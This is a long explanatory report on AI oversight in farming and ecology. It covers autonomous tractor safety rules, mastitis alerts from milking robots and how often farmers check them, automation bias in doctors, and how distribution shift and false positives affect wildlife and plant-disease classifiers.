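The strongest objection to the Californian rule is that it may protect people from a new danger by leaving them exposed to the existing dangers of working on or around tractors. Farming is among the most dangerous jobs in the United States, with 26 deaths a year for every 100,000 workers, compared with 14 for police officers. Evan Pope, a vice-president at Sabanto, told the Board that most of those deaths happen on or around tractors.

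Nine of the 14 people killed by tractors in California were crushed. Agri-Pulse's figures don't separate drivers crushed under overturned tractors from workers who were run over. Driverless tractors would have prevented the drivers' deaths, but might not have prevented the others. The committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors anywhere, because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors. No one keeps a full count of autonomous tractors either. Godwin's office neither registers nor inspects them, so even a complete list of accidents in Mendocino County would not yield an accident rate.

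Some of the safety benefits don't depend on removing the driver. Monarch's tractor measures the slope with a sensor, warns the operator and shuts off before it tips. It also won't run with an unbelted driver on board. The rule permits both features. Pesticide exposure is a better argument for driverless work, since no driver sits in the spray. But if the 2024 reading holds, growers can already spray without a driver in an empty field. The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, when the Board refused Monarch's petition, though it still applies to jobs that need a crew nearby. Little says these include many types of farm work (Rice Farming).

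### Testing livestock technology before sale

Unlike a tractor crew, a cow cannot report a close call or refuse to wear a faulty collar. In 2022 the animal scientist Frank Tuyttens and colleagues listed twelve threats to welfare from precision livestock farming, the use of sensors and software to monitor and manage individual animals. Four could harm animals directly:

- the equipment breaks down
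- the animal suffers from wearing it or adapting to it
- the model makes wrong predictions because nobody tested it properly on other farms
- the system leaves out the measures that matter most for welfare

Three more involve the farmer, who may rely on the technology too much or too little, spend less time with the animals, and lose the skill of reading them. Two concern the farm, which may rearrange its housing to suit the sensors or become more industrial. The last three are moral, in that people may come to value animals less compared with humans, treat them more as tools, and eat more of them. Tuyttens and colleagues present these as possible harms, and the later ones would be very hard to measure.

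Marian Dawkins, who studies animal behaviour at Oxford, is more hopeful, but attaches three conditions. First, people must agree on what welfare means; she proposes that animals are healthy and have what they want. Second, the system must give welfare priority in its decisions. Third, animals must fare better on working farms as well as in the developer's tests. A barn controller that saves on heating while the pigs huddle for warmth would fail the second condition, even if it measured the temperature accurately.

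The philosopher Ian Werkheiser is concerned that a system that watches the animals may change how farmers understand their duty to care for them. For example, a farmer who has learned to wait for alerts may stop looking at cows that have none. If the system has a sensitivity of 80%, it will raise no alert for one sick cow in five. A public authority could require farmers to keep inspecting their animals in person, though it would struggle to check how carefully they looked.

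The direct harms are easier to regulate. A Scottish proposal calls for quality assurance of livestock technology before it goes on sale, so that buyers do not have to find out how often a device fails by using it on their own herds. To be useful, such a check would need to report sensitivity and specificity on farms that supplied none of the training data, and to look for injuries from the hardware. Small farms would gain most, since they can rarely afford to run their own trials.

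One weakness of approval before sale, which the Californian growers also identified, is that the product keeps changing. John Deere updated its weed detector during the Arkansas trial, and the maker of a lameness detector could update it a month after it passed its test. If every update needed a new approval, farmers might wait a year for a correction that would help their cows. A regulator could instead keep a fixed set of recordings, run each new version on them, and order a new field test only when the results changed by more than a set amount.

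### Risks that no single farm controls

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, and colleagues examine how AI and robotics affect farming as a whole. Their concerns include lost jobs and skills, more power for the companies that own the technology, and a food supply more exposed to cyberattack. Inspecting and approving machines one at a time does little to address any of these.

This part of the case calls for authorities other than a workplace-safety board, and they could act without deciding whether a person must sit in the cab. Competition officials can act against a dominant supplier, as the FTC did over repairs. A security agency could require a tractor that loses its connection to stop safely or let a driver take over. Governments could also pay for training before drivers lose their jobs.

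## Do people catch the machine's mistakes, and what does checking cost?

The four views differ on who should be in charge, but nearly all their proposed arrangements rely on somebody noticing when the machine is wrong. Dairy farming is a good test of whether people do. An automatic milking system is a robot that milks cows without a person present and gives the farmer a list of cows that may have mastitis. The farmer can check any cow on the list by walking over to her and looking at her milk. Researchers can do the same, so they can count both the robot's mistakes and the ones the farmer catches.

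UW–Madison Extension's *Managing Mastitis in Automatic Milking Systems* divides the disease into two forms. A cow with clinical mastitis has visible symptoms, though in a mild case the only one is abnormal milk, often with flakes or clots. A cow with subclinical mastitis looks healthy and gives normal-looking milk, but the milk has a high somatic cell count, a sign that her immune system is responding to an infection. EU food rules require farmers to keep visibly abnormal milk out of the food supply. Farmers may sell milk from a subclinical case as long as the whole tank's cell count stays within the legal limit.

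### From milk to a list of cows

A person milking cows in a parlour can squirt out the first milk from each teat and look at it. A robot instead measures changes that accompany inflammation. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (2022), a study of milking robots in Bavaria, explains that inflammation makes the blood vessels in the udder leakier, which alters the ions in the milk and tends to raise its electrical conductivity. Conductivity also varies with temperature, fat content and the stage of lactation, so a single limit for all cows works badly. Because the robot measures each quarter of the udder separately, the software can compare a quarter with the other three or with its own recent readings.

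Milk yield helps because it often falls when a cow is ill. Some robots can also count somatic cells by staining them, or estimate the number with an automated version of a test that farmers do by hand.

Each manufacturer has its own rules for turning these measurements into a list. GEA's software lists a cow if, over her last four milkings, the quarter with the highest average conductivity was at least 30% above the lowest. Lemmer-Fullwood's flags a quarter if its reading differs from its ten-day average by at least 35% or is above a fixed limit. DeLaval's combines conductivity, blood in the milk and the time between milkings into an index, and the company advises farmers to check any cow that scores 1.4 or more. Lely's uses the most signals, including a 20% change in conductivity, a drop in daily yield and, where the robot has the sensor, a high cell count.

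Several of these are fixed rules rather than learned models, but the farmer has to decide which alerts to believe either way. None of the four companies defines clinical mastitis, and an alert means only that the cow may have an udder problem.

### One alert in six

Between September 2019 and August 2020, technicians from the Bavarian Animal Health Services visited 114 farms once each. They downloaded the milking robot's data and then examined every milking cow, feeling the udder and looking at milk from each quarter. Of the 7,096 cows they could match to robot data, 239 (3.4%) had clinical mastitis. The manufacturers' lists of cows with suspected mastitis had sensitivities of 61% to 78% and specificities of 79% to 92%. The international standard for milking robots is a sensitivity of at least 70% and a specificity of at least 99%.

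Raising specificity from 86% to 99% would remove most of the false alerts. If 34 of 1,000 cows had clinical mastitis, Lely's list, with a sensitivity of 78.2%, would include about 27 of them and miss seven. With a specificity of 86.2%, it would also include about 133 of the 966 cows without the disease, so only one in six of the farmer's 160 alerts would be right. At 99% specificity, the list would include only about ten cows without the disease, and nearly three in four alerts would be right.

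The table repeats the calculation for each manufacturer.

| List | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sick cows flagged, of 34 | Other cows flagged, of 966 | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | 61.4% | 89.3% | 21 | 103 | 17% |
| GEA | 75.9% | 79.2% | 26 | 201 | 11% |
| Lely | 78.2% | 86.2% | 27 | 133 | 17% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood | 67.6% | 92.2% | 23 | 75 | 23% |
| Lely with 99% specificity | 78.2% | 99% | 27 | 10 | 73% |

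Better sensitivity would barely help. Even if Lely's list included all 34 sick cows, it would still include the 133 others, and only one alert in five would be right.

The Bavarian researchers were generous in judging the detection of sick cows sufficient. DeLaval's and Lemmer-Fullwood's sensitivities are below 70%, and the researchers count them as meeting the standard because the margin of error extends above it. With only 37 to 78 sick cows per manufacturer, all four lists may meet the standard, but the data don't show that they do. The samples are also too small to rank the manufacturers reliably.

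But some of the false alerts are not really mistakes. Cows with high cell counts at both of their last two monthly milk tests were more likely to be listed without visible symptoms. Many probably had subclinical mastitis. Others may have been a day or two away from producing clots, which a single visit could not reveal.

### What farmers do with the list

The Bavarian study cites an estimate that people who milk cows themselves notice about 80% of clinical cases. Lely's list comes close to that rate if the farmer checks the cows on it.

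Farmers on seven Dutch farms mostly didn't catch their milking robots' mistakes. *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013) describes research by Klaske Buma, then a veterinary student, on farms with Lely robots around one village in the north of the Netherlands. Buma visited each farm five times, asked the farmer about that day's mastitis alerts, and then examined the milk of every cow on the list. Of 421 alerts, 39 were clinical cases, 128 were subclinical and 254 were neither. The farmers had checked 15 alerts and found 10 of the 39 clinical cases.

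Two thirds of the alerts that farmers checked were clinical cases, compared with 9% of the whole list. They checked a cow when her yield had dropped alarmingly, when a milking had failed, or when high conductivity coincided with flakes on the milk filter. The filter is an easy first test because it collects flakes from many cows at once. Farmers skipped an alert if the filter was clean, if the cow's yield was steady, if she had been on the list repeatedly, or if they had no time.

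These rules saved a lot of work but missed 29 clinical cases among the 406 unchecked alerts, or about one in 14. Each farmer would have had to examine an average of 12 cows a day to find them all.

The study is small and covers one make of robot. Its farmers had to be motivated to take part, so others may check even less. It recorded only what the farmers had found by the time of the visit, and they may have noticed some of the 29 cows later that day or week. Sick cows that the robot didn't list don't appear in the figures.

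A survey of Bavarian farmers gives a better impression. The team behind the 2022 study asked its participants how they used their lists, and 47 of the 108 farmers contacted completed the questionnaire. *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices for and satisfaction with the detection* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that 68% read the list twice a day, as official German guidance recommends, and that reading it took a median of five minutes a day.

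Farmers who read the alert list don't always check the cows on it. The median herd had 65 cows, so at Lely's rates it would generate about ten alerts per reading. Five minutes a day, split over two readings, allows about 15 seconds for each alert. Under German guidance, farmers should examine every flagged cow immediately, but 42% of the respondents checked a cow only after four or more warnings in a row. Some 57% agreed that they no longer checked "chronic" cows, which trigger alerts repeatedly without visible symptoms. About 53% said they often checked a newly flagged cow within 12 hours, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 23%.

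The survey and the Dutch visits can both be right, since a farmer can read every alert and still examine few cows. But people tend to describe their habits favourably, so the visits are better evidence of what farmers do. If the Dutch farmers' rate of 10 in 39 applied to Lely's list in Bavaria, farmers would find about seven of the 34 sick cows (20%) through the list by the time of a visit. A person in a milking parlour would find about 27. The comparison is rough because it combines data from two countries and two periods, and farmers also find sick cows in other ways, such as noticing that one is late for milking.

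### When a check pays

It would be easy to call these farmers careless, but most of the checks they skipped would have found nothing urgent. A check is worth making if

chance that the alert is true × loss avoided > cost of the check.

The loss avoided is the difference in cost between finding a cow with mastitis now and finding her when the farmer would otherwise have noticed, not the whole cost of the case. A day's delay may be very expensive if the infection is severe, but it may cost nothing if the case is mild and would have cleared up without treatment.

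Suppose that a check takes five minutes and costs €2 in labour, and that finding a clinical case early saves the farmer €30 on average. Both prices are invented for illustration. A check then pays if the alert has more than a one in 15 chance of being true. An alert from Lely's list in Bavaria has a one in six chance, so checking it is worth €5. In the Dutch study, 13% of new alerts were clinical cases, which makes a check worth about €4. Only 4.6% of repeated alerts were, so checking one is worth about €1.40, and at these prices it makes financial sense for farmers to ignore them.

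If finding a case early saved €30, the 406 alerts that the Dutch farmers skipped would have been worth €2.14 each, barely more than the cost of checking them. If it saved €100, skipping them would have lost the farmers money. *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* acknowledges that nobody knew which figure was closer to the truth, because it was unclear how a few days' delay affected the cow's recovery.

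Others also bear some of the loss. The cow is in pain for longer, and customers may drink milk that should have been withheld. If these losses came to another €30 a case, checking a repeated alert would be worth €2.78 and should go ahead, but the farmer would still gain only €1.39. Telling farmers to be more diligent won't change that gain, but a rule with inspections might, and so might a milk buyer who pays for proof of the check.

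Any such rule would have to allow for the time that checking takes. Ten checks a day at five minutes each take 50 minutes, whereas the Bavarian farmers reported spending a median of ten minutes a day assessing udder health in the barn. Four fifths of them monitored the lists almost entirely alone. Many farmers buy a robot to reduce their workload, and checking every alert would use up much of the time it saves.

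Gaube and colleagues say that catching a machine's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Milking robots meet all three conditions because clots in the milk are easy to see, farmers recognise them and a vet can treat the cow. Farmers still leave most alerts unchecked. Time, which Gaube and colleagues list separately as an organisational factor, seems to matter at least as much here.

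### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means trusting a machine too much, as Wu, the Chinese sesame farmer, did when he sprayed his crop on an app's advice. Dairy farmers who ignore alerts have the opposite problem. The best recent experiments on automation bias come from human medicine, where researchers can deliberately insert errors and see who catches them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and judge its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the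 others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14-point difference may overstate the harm done by wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so the difference also includes the help that the other group got from correct advice. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice.

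A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists read breast scans with AI prompts. When the AI wrongly marked scans as clear, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also rested on the images less often and for less time, so they searched less thoroughly as well as deferring to the AI's result.

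The equivalent on a dairy farm is a sick cow who is not on the list. In the example of 1,000 cows, 840 have no alert, and seven of those have clinical mastitis. Examining all 840 at five minutes each would take 70 hours, or about ten hours for each sick cow found, which no farmer could justify. Walking through the barn takes far less time and will reveal a cow who is lying down or off her feed, but not one whose only symptom is a few clots in her milk. The Bavarian researchers insist that farmers still make these rounds several times a day, because a cow with a severe infection may be too ill to walk to the robot that tests her milk.

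Even the best of the four Bavarian lists missed more than a fifth of the clinical cases. A specialist quoted in Dairy Herd Management's *Why We Need Technology and Human Expertise* says "you don't have to check every cow because the system has checked every cow", which reasonably describes how sensors save labour but doesn't account for the cases they miss.

Farmers can also be too sceptical of good advice. In an economic experiment on crop-management tools, *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) found that most farmers valued an AI tool as much as a human adviser only if it performed 11% to 30% better. If it performed equally well, it had to be 21% to 56% cheaper.

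Whether a person trusts a machine too much or too little probably depends on which of its mistakes they see. A dairy farmer who examines a flagged cow and finds normal milk learns about a false alert within minutes. Missed cases take much longer to discover, and some clear up before anyone notices. In the Bavarian survey, 48% of farmers agreed that there were too many false alerts, while 68% were satisfied with the robot's detection of clinical mastitis. Farmers experience false alerts directly, but their satisfaction with detection is weak evidence of how many sick cows the robot misses, because, as Bausewein and colleagues note, farmers could estimate that number only with considerable extra effort.

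### Losing the eye for a sick cow

Farmers with milking robots also get less practice at inspecting milk. Someone who milks 65 cows twice a day in a parlour can look at milk 130 times a day, while a farmer with a robot who checked all ten alerts would look about ten times. The Dutch farmers made 15 checks over 35 farm visits, which is less than one check every two days.

None of the mastitis studies measured whether this makes farmers worse at recognising a sick cow. The Dutch farmers picked their 15 alerts well, so they had not lost their judgement, but they may have acquired it while milking in a parlour. A farmer who starts out with a robot would have to learn it some other way. Windemuller, the Michigan dairy farmer, never had an experienced herdsman's eye for a sick cow, and sensors helped make up for that. A farm can therefore benefit from the technology and still become less able to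 manage when the sensors fail.

Vets have similar worries about their profession. Dr Redmond, a vet, told the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) that without better teaching about AI "we risk a generation of veterinarians who can't tell when a model is wrong". This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. The Pakistani trial partly supports the concern, but it tested doctors for only 75 minutes, and losing a skill takes years.

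### Shorter lists and adjustable thresholds

If farmers have time for only a few checks, software could list the most likely cases first. In 2010, Steeneveld, van der Gaag and colleagues tested this idea in *Discriminating between true-positive and false-positive clinical mastitis alerts from automatic milking systems*, using two years of data from a Dutch research farm. The robots there had raised 11,156 alerts, and the researchers counted 159 of them (1.4%) as true.

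That share is far lower than in Bavaria, although the specificity was higher, at 97.8%. The main reason is that Steeneveld and colleagues counted milkings rather than cows. They recorded 227 clinical cases in more than 500,000 milkings, so even a small error rate produced thousands of false alerts. They also counted only the last alert before a diagnosis as true. Staff checked only about 40% of alerts, so some alerts classed as false may have been cases nobody found.

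Their model estimated the chance that each alert was true from details such as the milk's conductivity and colour, the drop in yield and the cow's history. A cut-off then removed the alerts least likely to be true. The table shows results for cows whose data the researchers had not used to build the model. The last column is the total number of alerts divided by the number of true ones.

| Aim of the cut-off | True alerts kept | False alerts left | Alerts to check per true one |
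|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 52 | 3,636 | 71 |
| Keep at least 95% of true alerts | 50 | 2,527 | 52 |
| Keep at least 90% | 47 | 2,363 | 51 |
| Keep at least 80% | 42 | 1,568 | 38 |

The first cut removes 1,109 false alerts and two true ones, so at €2 a check the farmer would save more than €1,100 for each case missed. Going from the 90% cut-off to the 80% one saves only about €320 for each extra case missed, which is still worthwhile if an early find is worth €30 but not if it is worth €500. These figures are rough because they come from only 52 true alerts on one farm, and Steeneveld and colleagues say that other farms would need their own model or one built from many farms. Ranking lowers the cost of checking, but the cost remains high because even the shortest list has 38 alerts for each true one.

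Simple rules for choosing which alerts to check did worse. Checking only those with very high conductivity would have missed 55% of the true alerts, and checking only cows with no recent alerts would have missed half.

Waiting for repeated warnings, as many Bavarian farmers do, also looks like a poor rule. On the research farm, 2% of alerts were true if the cow had had none in the preceding days, compared with 0.6% if she had had four or more. The Dutch village farms showed the same pattern. This may be partly because staff had already examined many of the cows with repeated alerts and found nothing. A farmer who waits for the fourth warning before examining a cow has no earlier examination to rely on.

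Another remedy is to let farmers set the threshold. In Bavaria, raising DeLaval's threshold from 1.4 to 2.0 markedly improved specificity but drastically reduced sensitivity. Steeneveld and colleagues suggest that a farmer could lower the threshold when the whole tank's cell count starts to rise, which is a sensible use of free information. Letting farmers set the threshold is risky, though, because they experience false alerts every day and rarely learn of missed cases, so they have much more reason to raise it than to lower it again.

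The right threshold also depends on what an alert triggers. A false alert wastes a few minutes at most if it only puts a cow on a list, but it wastes a whole milking if the robot diverts her milk automatically. As Ammar and colleagues recommend in ecology, the software could use a lower threshold for listing a cow than for diverting her milk.

People may also check better if they know how reliable each piece of advice is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 72 doctors with AI training, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than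 the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error, so those models did part of the checking. This check would be harder to copy in a milking robot that relies on conductivity alone, because a second model using the same readings would tend to make the same mistakes. A separate source of information, such as a cell count, would be more useful. The Bavarian researchers recommend adding monthly test results to the software, although Steeneveld and colleagues found that a cow's history did little to separate true alerts from false ones once they knew the details of the alert.

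Training is also worth improving, since 29% of the surveyed farmers did not feel that the robot's manufacturer had instructed them well. Better training would not give farmers more time for checks, however.

### A trial that would settle the matter

In their June 2026 conference talk, *Ethical and practical trade-offs in AI- and sensor-based disease detection*, Roelofs and van Knegsel describe a chain from sensors to information, then to a decision and an outcome. The Bavarian study measured the information, and the Dutch study measured the decision. Evidence is missing on the outcome, meaning whether cows recover better when farmers check more alerts.

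A trial could assign robot farms at random to three groups. One would keep the ordinary list, another would get a ranked short list, and the third would get the ordinary list plus a paid worker to examine every flagged cow within 12 hours. Technicians who didn't know a farm's group would visit occasionally and examine all the cows, including those without alerts. The researchers would record how long each case went untreated, whether the cow recovered, how much antibiotic she received, how much milk the farm discarded and how many hours people spent on checks. They could then replace the invented €30 with a figure based on these measurements.

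The trial would not have to be very large. If 70% of cows recovered under the ordinary list and 80% with prompt checks, it would need about 300 clinical cases in each group to detect the difference reliably. A herd of 65 has about two cases at any time, so seven well-spaced visits to each of 20 farms would yield roughly 300 cases. The real trial would need more farms, because cows in the same herd share a barn and a farmer, which makes their results less independent.

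To test for loss of skill, the researchers could ask farmers to pick out the sick cows without seeing the list, at the start and again after two or three years. Farmers who still milk in a parlour would be the comparison group. Technicians would have to visit infrequently throughout the trial, because a technician who finds a sick cow has to tell the farmer, which ends the delay the trial is meant to measure.

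## Do the models hold up on a new farm, season or habitat?

An ecologist can't check a model's labels on 200,000 photographs from a new forest as easily as a farmer can check its assessment of one cow, and a species list that is 70% right looks much like one that is 95% right. How much supervision a model needs therefore depends on whether its test results still apply where people use it. An occasional check is enough if they do. Otherwise, somebody has to measure the errors again at every new site, and few farms or conservation projects employ anyone to do that.

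The weed detectors that did badly on unfamiliar datasets show how much distribution shift can hurt performance. Camera traps give the clearest example of how such shift arises.

### Learning the background

A camera trap automatically takes pictures when a warm animal passes its sensor. It often stays in one spot for months, so thousands of pictures may show the same fallen log. If most of the animals at that camera are deer, a network may learn to associate the log with deer, much as the model that told wolves from huskies learned to look for snow. The network will usually be right at that camera, but it may mislabel a fox in front of the log or a deer anywhere else.

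Engineers usually test a model on a randomly chosen share of the images, held back from training, but this doesn't show whether the model will work under new conditions. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so many test images are nearly identical to training images taken a second earlier, and the model can score well by recognising the scene. A fair test needs pictures from cameras that supplied no training images.

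*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used pictures from 20 camera traps to show that a classifier makes more errors in new places. The classifier mislabelled 19% of new pictures from familiar cameras and 41% from unfamiliar ones. Cropping each picture to the animal removed much of the background and reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate for unfamiliar cameras was still more than twice as high.

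Sound recordings have the same problem. In *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), a classifier was right 70% of the time when the researchers split short clips at random between training and testing, but only 41% of the time when they kept all the clips from each recording in the same set.

Training and test data can also overlap by accident. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested wildlife models on photographs from MammalWeb, a British volunteer project, and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 photographs were exact copies of images in the training archive. Fergus removed every burst that contained a copy, which left 20,212 photographs.

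### Finding animals and naming them

In most current systems, a detector such as MegaDetector finds the animal and crops the picture, and a classifier then names the species. Google's SpeciesNet combines MegaDetector with a classifier that has more than 2,000 labels. According to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), it also filters its predictions by the country where the picture was taken and gives a broader label, such as a family, when its confidence is low.

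The first step, finding the animals, now works well in new places. In Fergus's test, the sixth version of MegaDetector found about 97% of the animals, but naming them was harder. The table compares SpeciesNet with DeepFaune, a European model developed in France, and with two versions of DeepFaune that Fergus retrained on 28 British classes. In the last column, a broader answer also counts as correct, such as "squirrel" for a grey squirrel.

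| Model | Exact species right | Right at the broader level |
|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% |
| DeepFaune 1.5 | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Fergus built the two British models and chose their detector partly because it did well on these images, so the comparison may favour them a little. SpeciesNet's low scores are also less bad than they look, because it labelled 2,609 images "rabbit and hare family". An ecologist can see from that label that a person still needs to identify the species, which wouldn't be clear from a wrong species name.

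Accuracy was much lower for rare species than the averages suggest. On photographs from its training sites, DeepFaune-UK separated red squirrels from grey ones almost perfectly. The MammalWeb set had only three pictures of red squirrels, all from one burst, and both versions of the model misclassified all three as grey. Three pictures are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that near-perfect results at the training sites don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

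Version 1.3 made the opposite error with muntjac, a small invasive deer. It labelled 242 images as muntjac, all of them wrongly. Most showed roe deer, and the three images that did show muntjac got other labels. England and Wales have closed seasons for culling roe deer but none for muntjac, so a manager who relied on these labels could plan an unlawful cull.

A model can also get worse over time at the same site. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 cameras for at least six months each, as seasons changed and animals came and went. They tested BioCLIP 2, a large model pretrained on biological images and text, and gave it the species to expect at each camera. It scored above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

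Retraining a model on each site's own photographs can make it less accurate. At 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues updated the model with all the earlier labelled pictures and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, partly because a few common species dominated the training pictures. A method that changed fewer of the model's internal numbers and compensated for the imbalance between species raised accuracy to 82.2%.

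Varying the backgrounds in training pictures seems to help more than adding pictures. AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025) describes a model for bighorn sheep that reached almost 90% accuracy with 10,000 training images from a range of local settings, and did about as well at new sites in the region. Fergus found that training on a tenth of the pictures gave about the same accuracy on the MammalWeb images as training on the full set. A team with a limited budget should therefore label a few pictures from many places before labeling thousands from one.

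### Diseased leaves in the laboratory and the field

Plant disease models face a similar change when they move from the laboratory to the farm. The most widely used training collection, PlantVillage, has about 54,000 pictures of leaves, mostly against plain backgrounds. A farmer's photograph may also include soil, fingers, shadows and other leaves.

*AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) measured the gap with photographs of 16 crops and 41 diseases. It used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. ResNet-50 is a conventional image network, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a larger model pretrained on pictures and text.

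| Training photographs | Model | F1 on laboratory photographs | F1 on field photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 4.3 |
| Laboratory only | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 24.6 |
| Field only | ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 73.2 |
| Field only | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.7 | 73.8 |
| Both | ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 69.9 |
| Both | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.8 | 78.4 |

Part of the drop from 96.7 to 4.3 may come from diseases with few laboratory pictures to learn from, but the background also matters. *TinyCNN* (2026) used heat maps to show which parts of a picture influenced a model's answer. It found that accuracy collapsed on field photographs as the areas influencing the answer shifted away from the leaf.

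A combined score can hide poor results on field photographs. ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of picture scored 91.0 on the whole test set but only 69.9 on the field photographs. Even the 78.4 in the last row is probably too high for a new farm, because the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) cites a study of more than 220,000 field photographs in which models scored 98.2 to 99.5 when the training and test pictures came from the same field. Accuracy drops sharply when the test pictures come from somewhere else.

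Pooling pictures from many countries is a common proposal. Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, using six collections from the United States, Africa and India. A model trained on PlantVillage scored 99.07 on PlantVillage pictures but 12.88 on PlantDoc, a small collection of field photographs. Training on all six collections raised the PlantDoc score to 39.64.

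That gain is less encouraging because the pool included PlantDoc's own training pictures. A model trained on PlantDoc alone scored 58.09. PlantDoc supplied only about 1.5% of the pooled images, so the other collections may have outweighed it in training. A farm advisory service may benefit more from a modest set of local photographs than from a huge set taken elsewhere.

### How false detections invent a population

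Ecologists usually use the labels to estimate where a species lives or whether it is declining, and small errors in the labels can lead to much larger errors in those estimates.

Suppose that ecologists put cameras at 100 forest sites, and that pine martens live at five of them. Each camera takes 300 pictures of other things, and the classifier wrongly labels one in 1,000 of these "marten". That is a specificity of 99.9%, far better than any of the mastitis lists. The chance that a site without martens gets at least one false marten is

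1 − 0.999^300 = 26%.

About 25 of the 95 empty sites will therefore appear to have martens. If the system also flags 90% of the real marten sites, the map will show about 29 occupied sites instead of five.

False positives also inflate species counts. In *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections*, a false-positive rate of 2% raised the count from 40 to 67. A single false detection adds an absent species to the list, and there are many chances for one to occur.

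If the ecologists know the error rates, they can correct the total:

true share = (share of sites flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate).

Here the formula gives (0.291 − 0.259) / (0.90 − 0.259) = 0.05, or five sites, which is correct. But it doesn't show which five sites they are. With only 100 sites, chance variation in the number flagged could also put the estimate anywhere from zero to about 19 sites.

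The correction is also sensitive to small changes in the error rate. Suppose the classifier's error rate rises from 1 to 1.2 in 1,000 when the leaves fall in autumn. An ecologist who still uses the old rate will estimate 11 sites and may report that martens have doubled.

For a rare species, checking the pictures by eye is much easier. The system would wrongly label only about 30 of 30,000 pictures as martens, so an ecologist could check every picture labelled "marten" in a few minutes. *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* supports this approach for sound recordings. When people listened to the clips the classifier picked out and then used a standard statistical model, they got accurate estimates with little effort. More elaborate models that allow for false positives could do as well, but their results depended on choices such as the threshold. The finding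 applies to a good classifier and a species that is easy to detect.

Checking the flagged pictures does not reveal animals that the system missed. To account for those, ecologists use occupancy models, which separate the chance that a species lives at a site from the chance of detecting it there on a given day. If the daily chance of detection is 20%, a camera will miss a resident marten for ten days running about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Repeated days of recording let the model estimate the daily chance of detection and allow for it. However, the standard version assumes that every detection is real, so a single false detection makes a site count as occupied.

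Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, extend these models to use the classifier's scores as evidence:

odds that the detection is real = odds before seeing the score × how much more common such a score is in real detections.

Suppose a marten has a 1% chance of appearing on a given day at a site it uses, and a score of 0.9 is 20 times as common in real detections as in false ones. A detection with that score then has only about a 17% chance of being real. The software then picks out the samples from which the ecologist should learn most, by reviewing them, about where the species lives. When an expert labels a sample, the label replaces the score.

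In tests on camera-trap pictures and bird recordings, this method produced conclusions close to those from fully labelled data, with far fewer expert checks. But Haucke and colleagues tested only the 25 most common species in the pictures and the 50 most common birds in the recordings, because very rare species are hard to model even with complete labels. The method is therefore unproven for rarer species, which are often the ones conservationists worry about most.

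In *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025) compared two AI classifiers with volunteers in Doñana National Park in Spain, using 51,588 pictures that experts had labelled. Occupancy estimates were generally more biased when based on AI labels than on volunteers' labels. For rarer animals such as rabbits and hares, the estimates were too high in some parts of the park and too low in others, so one correction for a whole region may not work. In their simulations, the strongest predictor of bad estimates was a low positive predictive value, the share of a classifier's identifications of a species that are correct.

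### What 300 correct answers prove

Nobody can check all 30,000 pictures, but an ecologist can estimate an upper limit on the error rate from a random sample. An ecologist who finds no errors in a sample of 300 can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 300, or 1%. If there is one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The arithmetic is the same as for accident-free tractor hours. At ten seconds a picture, the check takes 50 minutes.

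An audit sample has to suit the question it is meant to answer. In the marten example, a random sample of 300 pictures would contain no pictures mislabelled as martens about three times in four. If the other labels were all correct, the audit would then find no errors, even though the map showed 24 sites too many. Researchers interested in martens should check the marten labels separately, and should also sample the pictures labelled "empty" for animals the detector missed. The pictures should come from different bursts and many cameras, because 300 frames of the same badger provide little more information than one.

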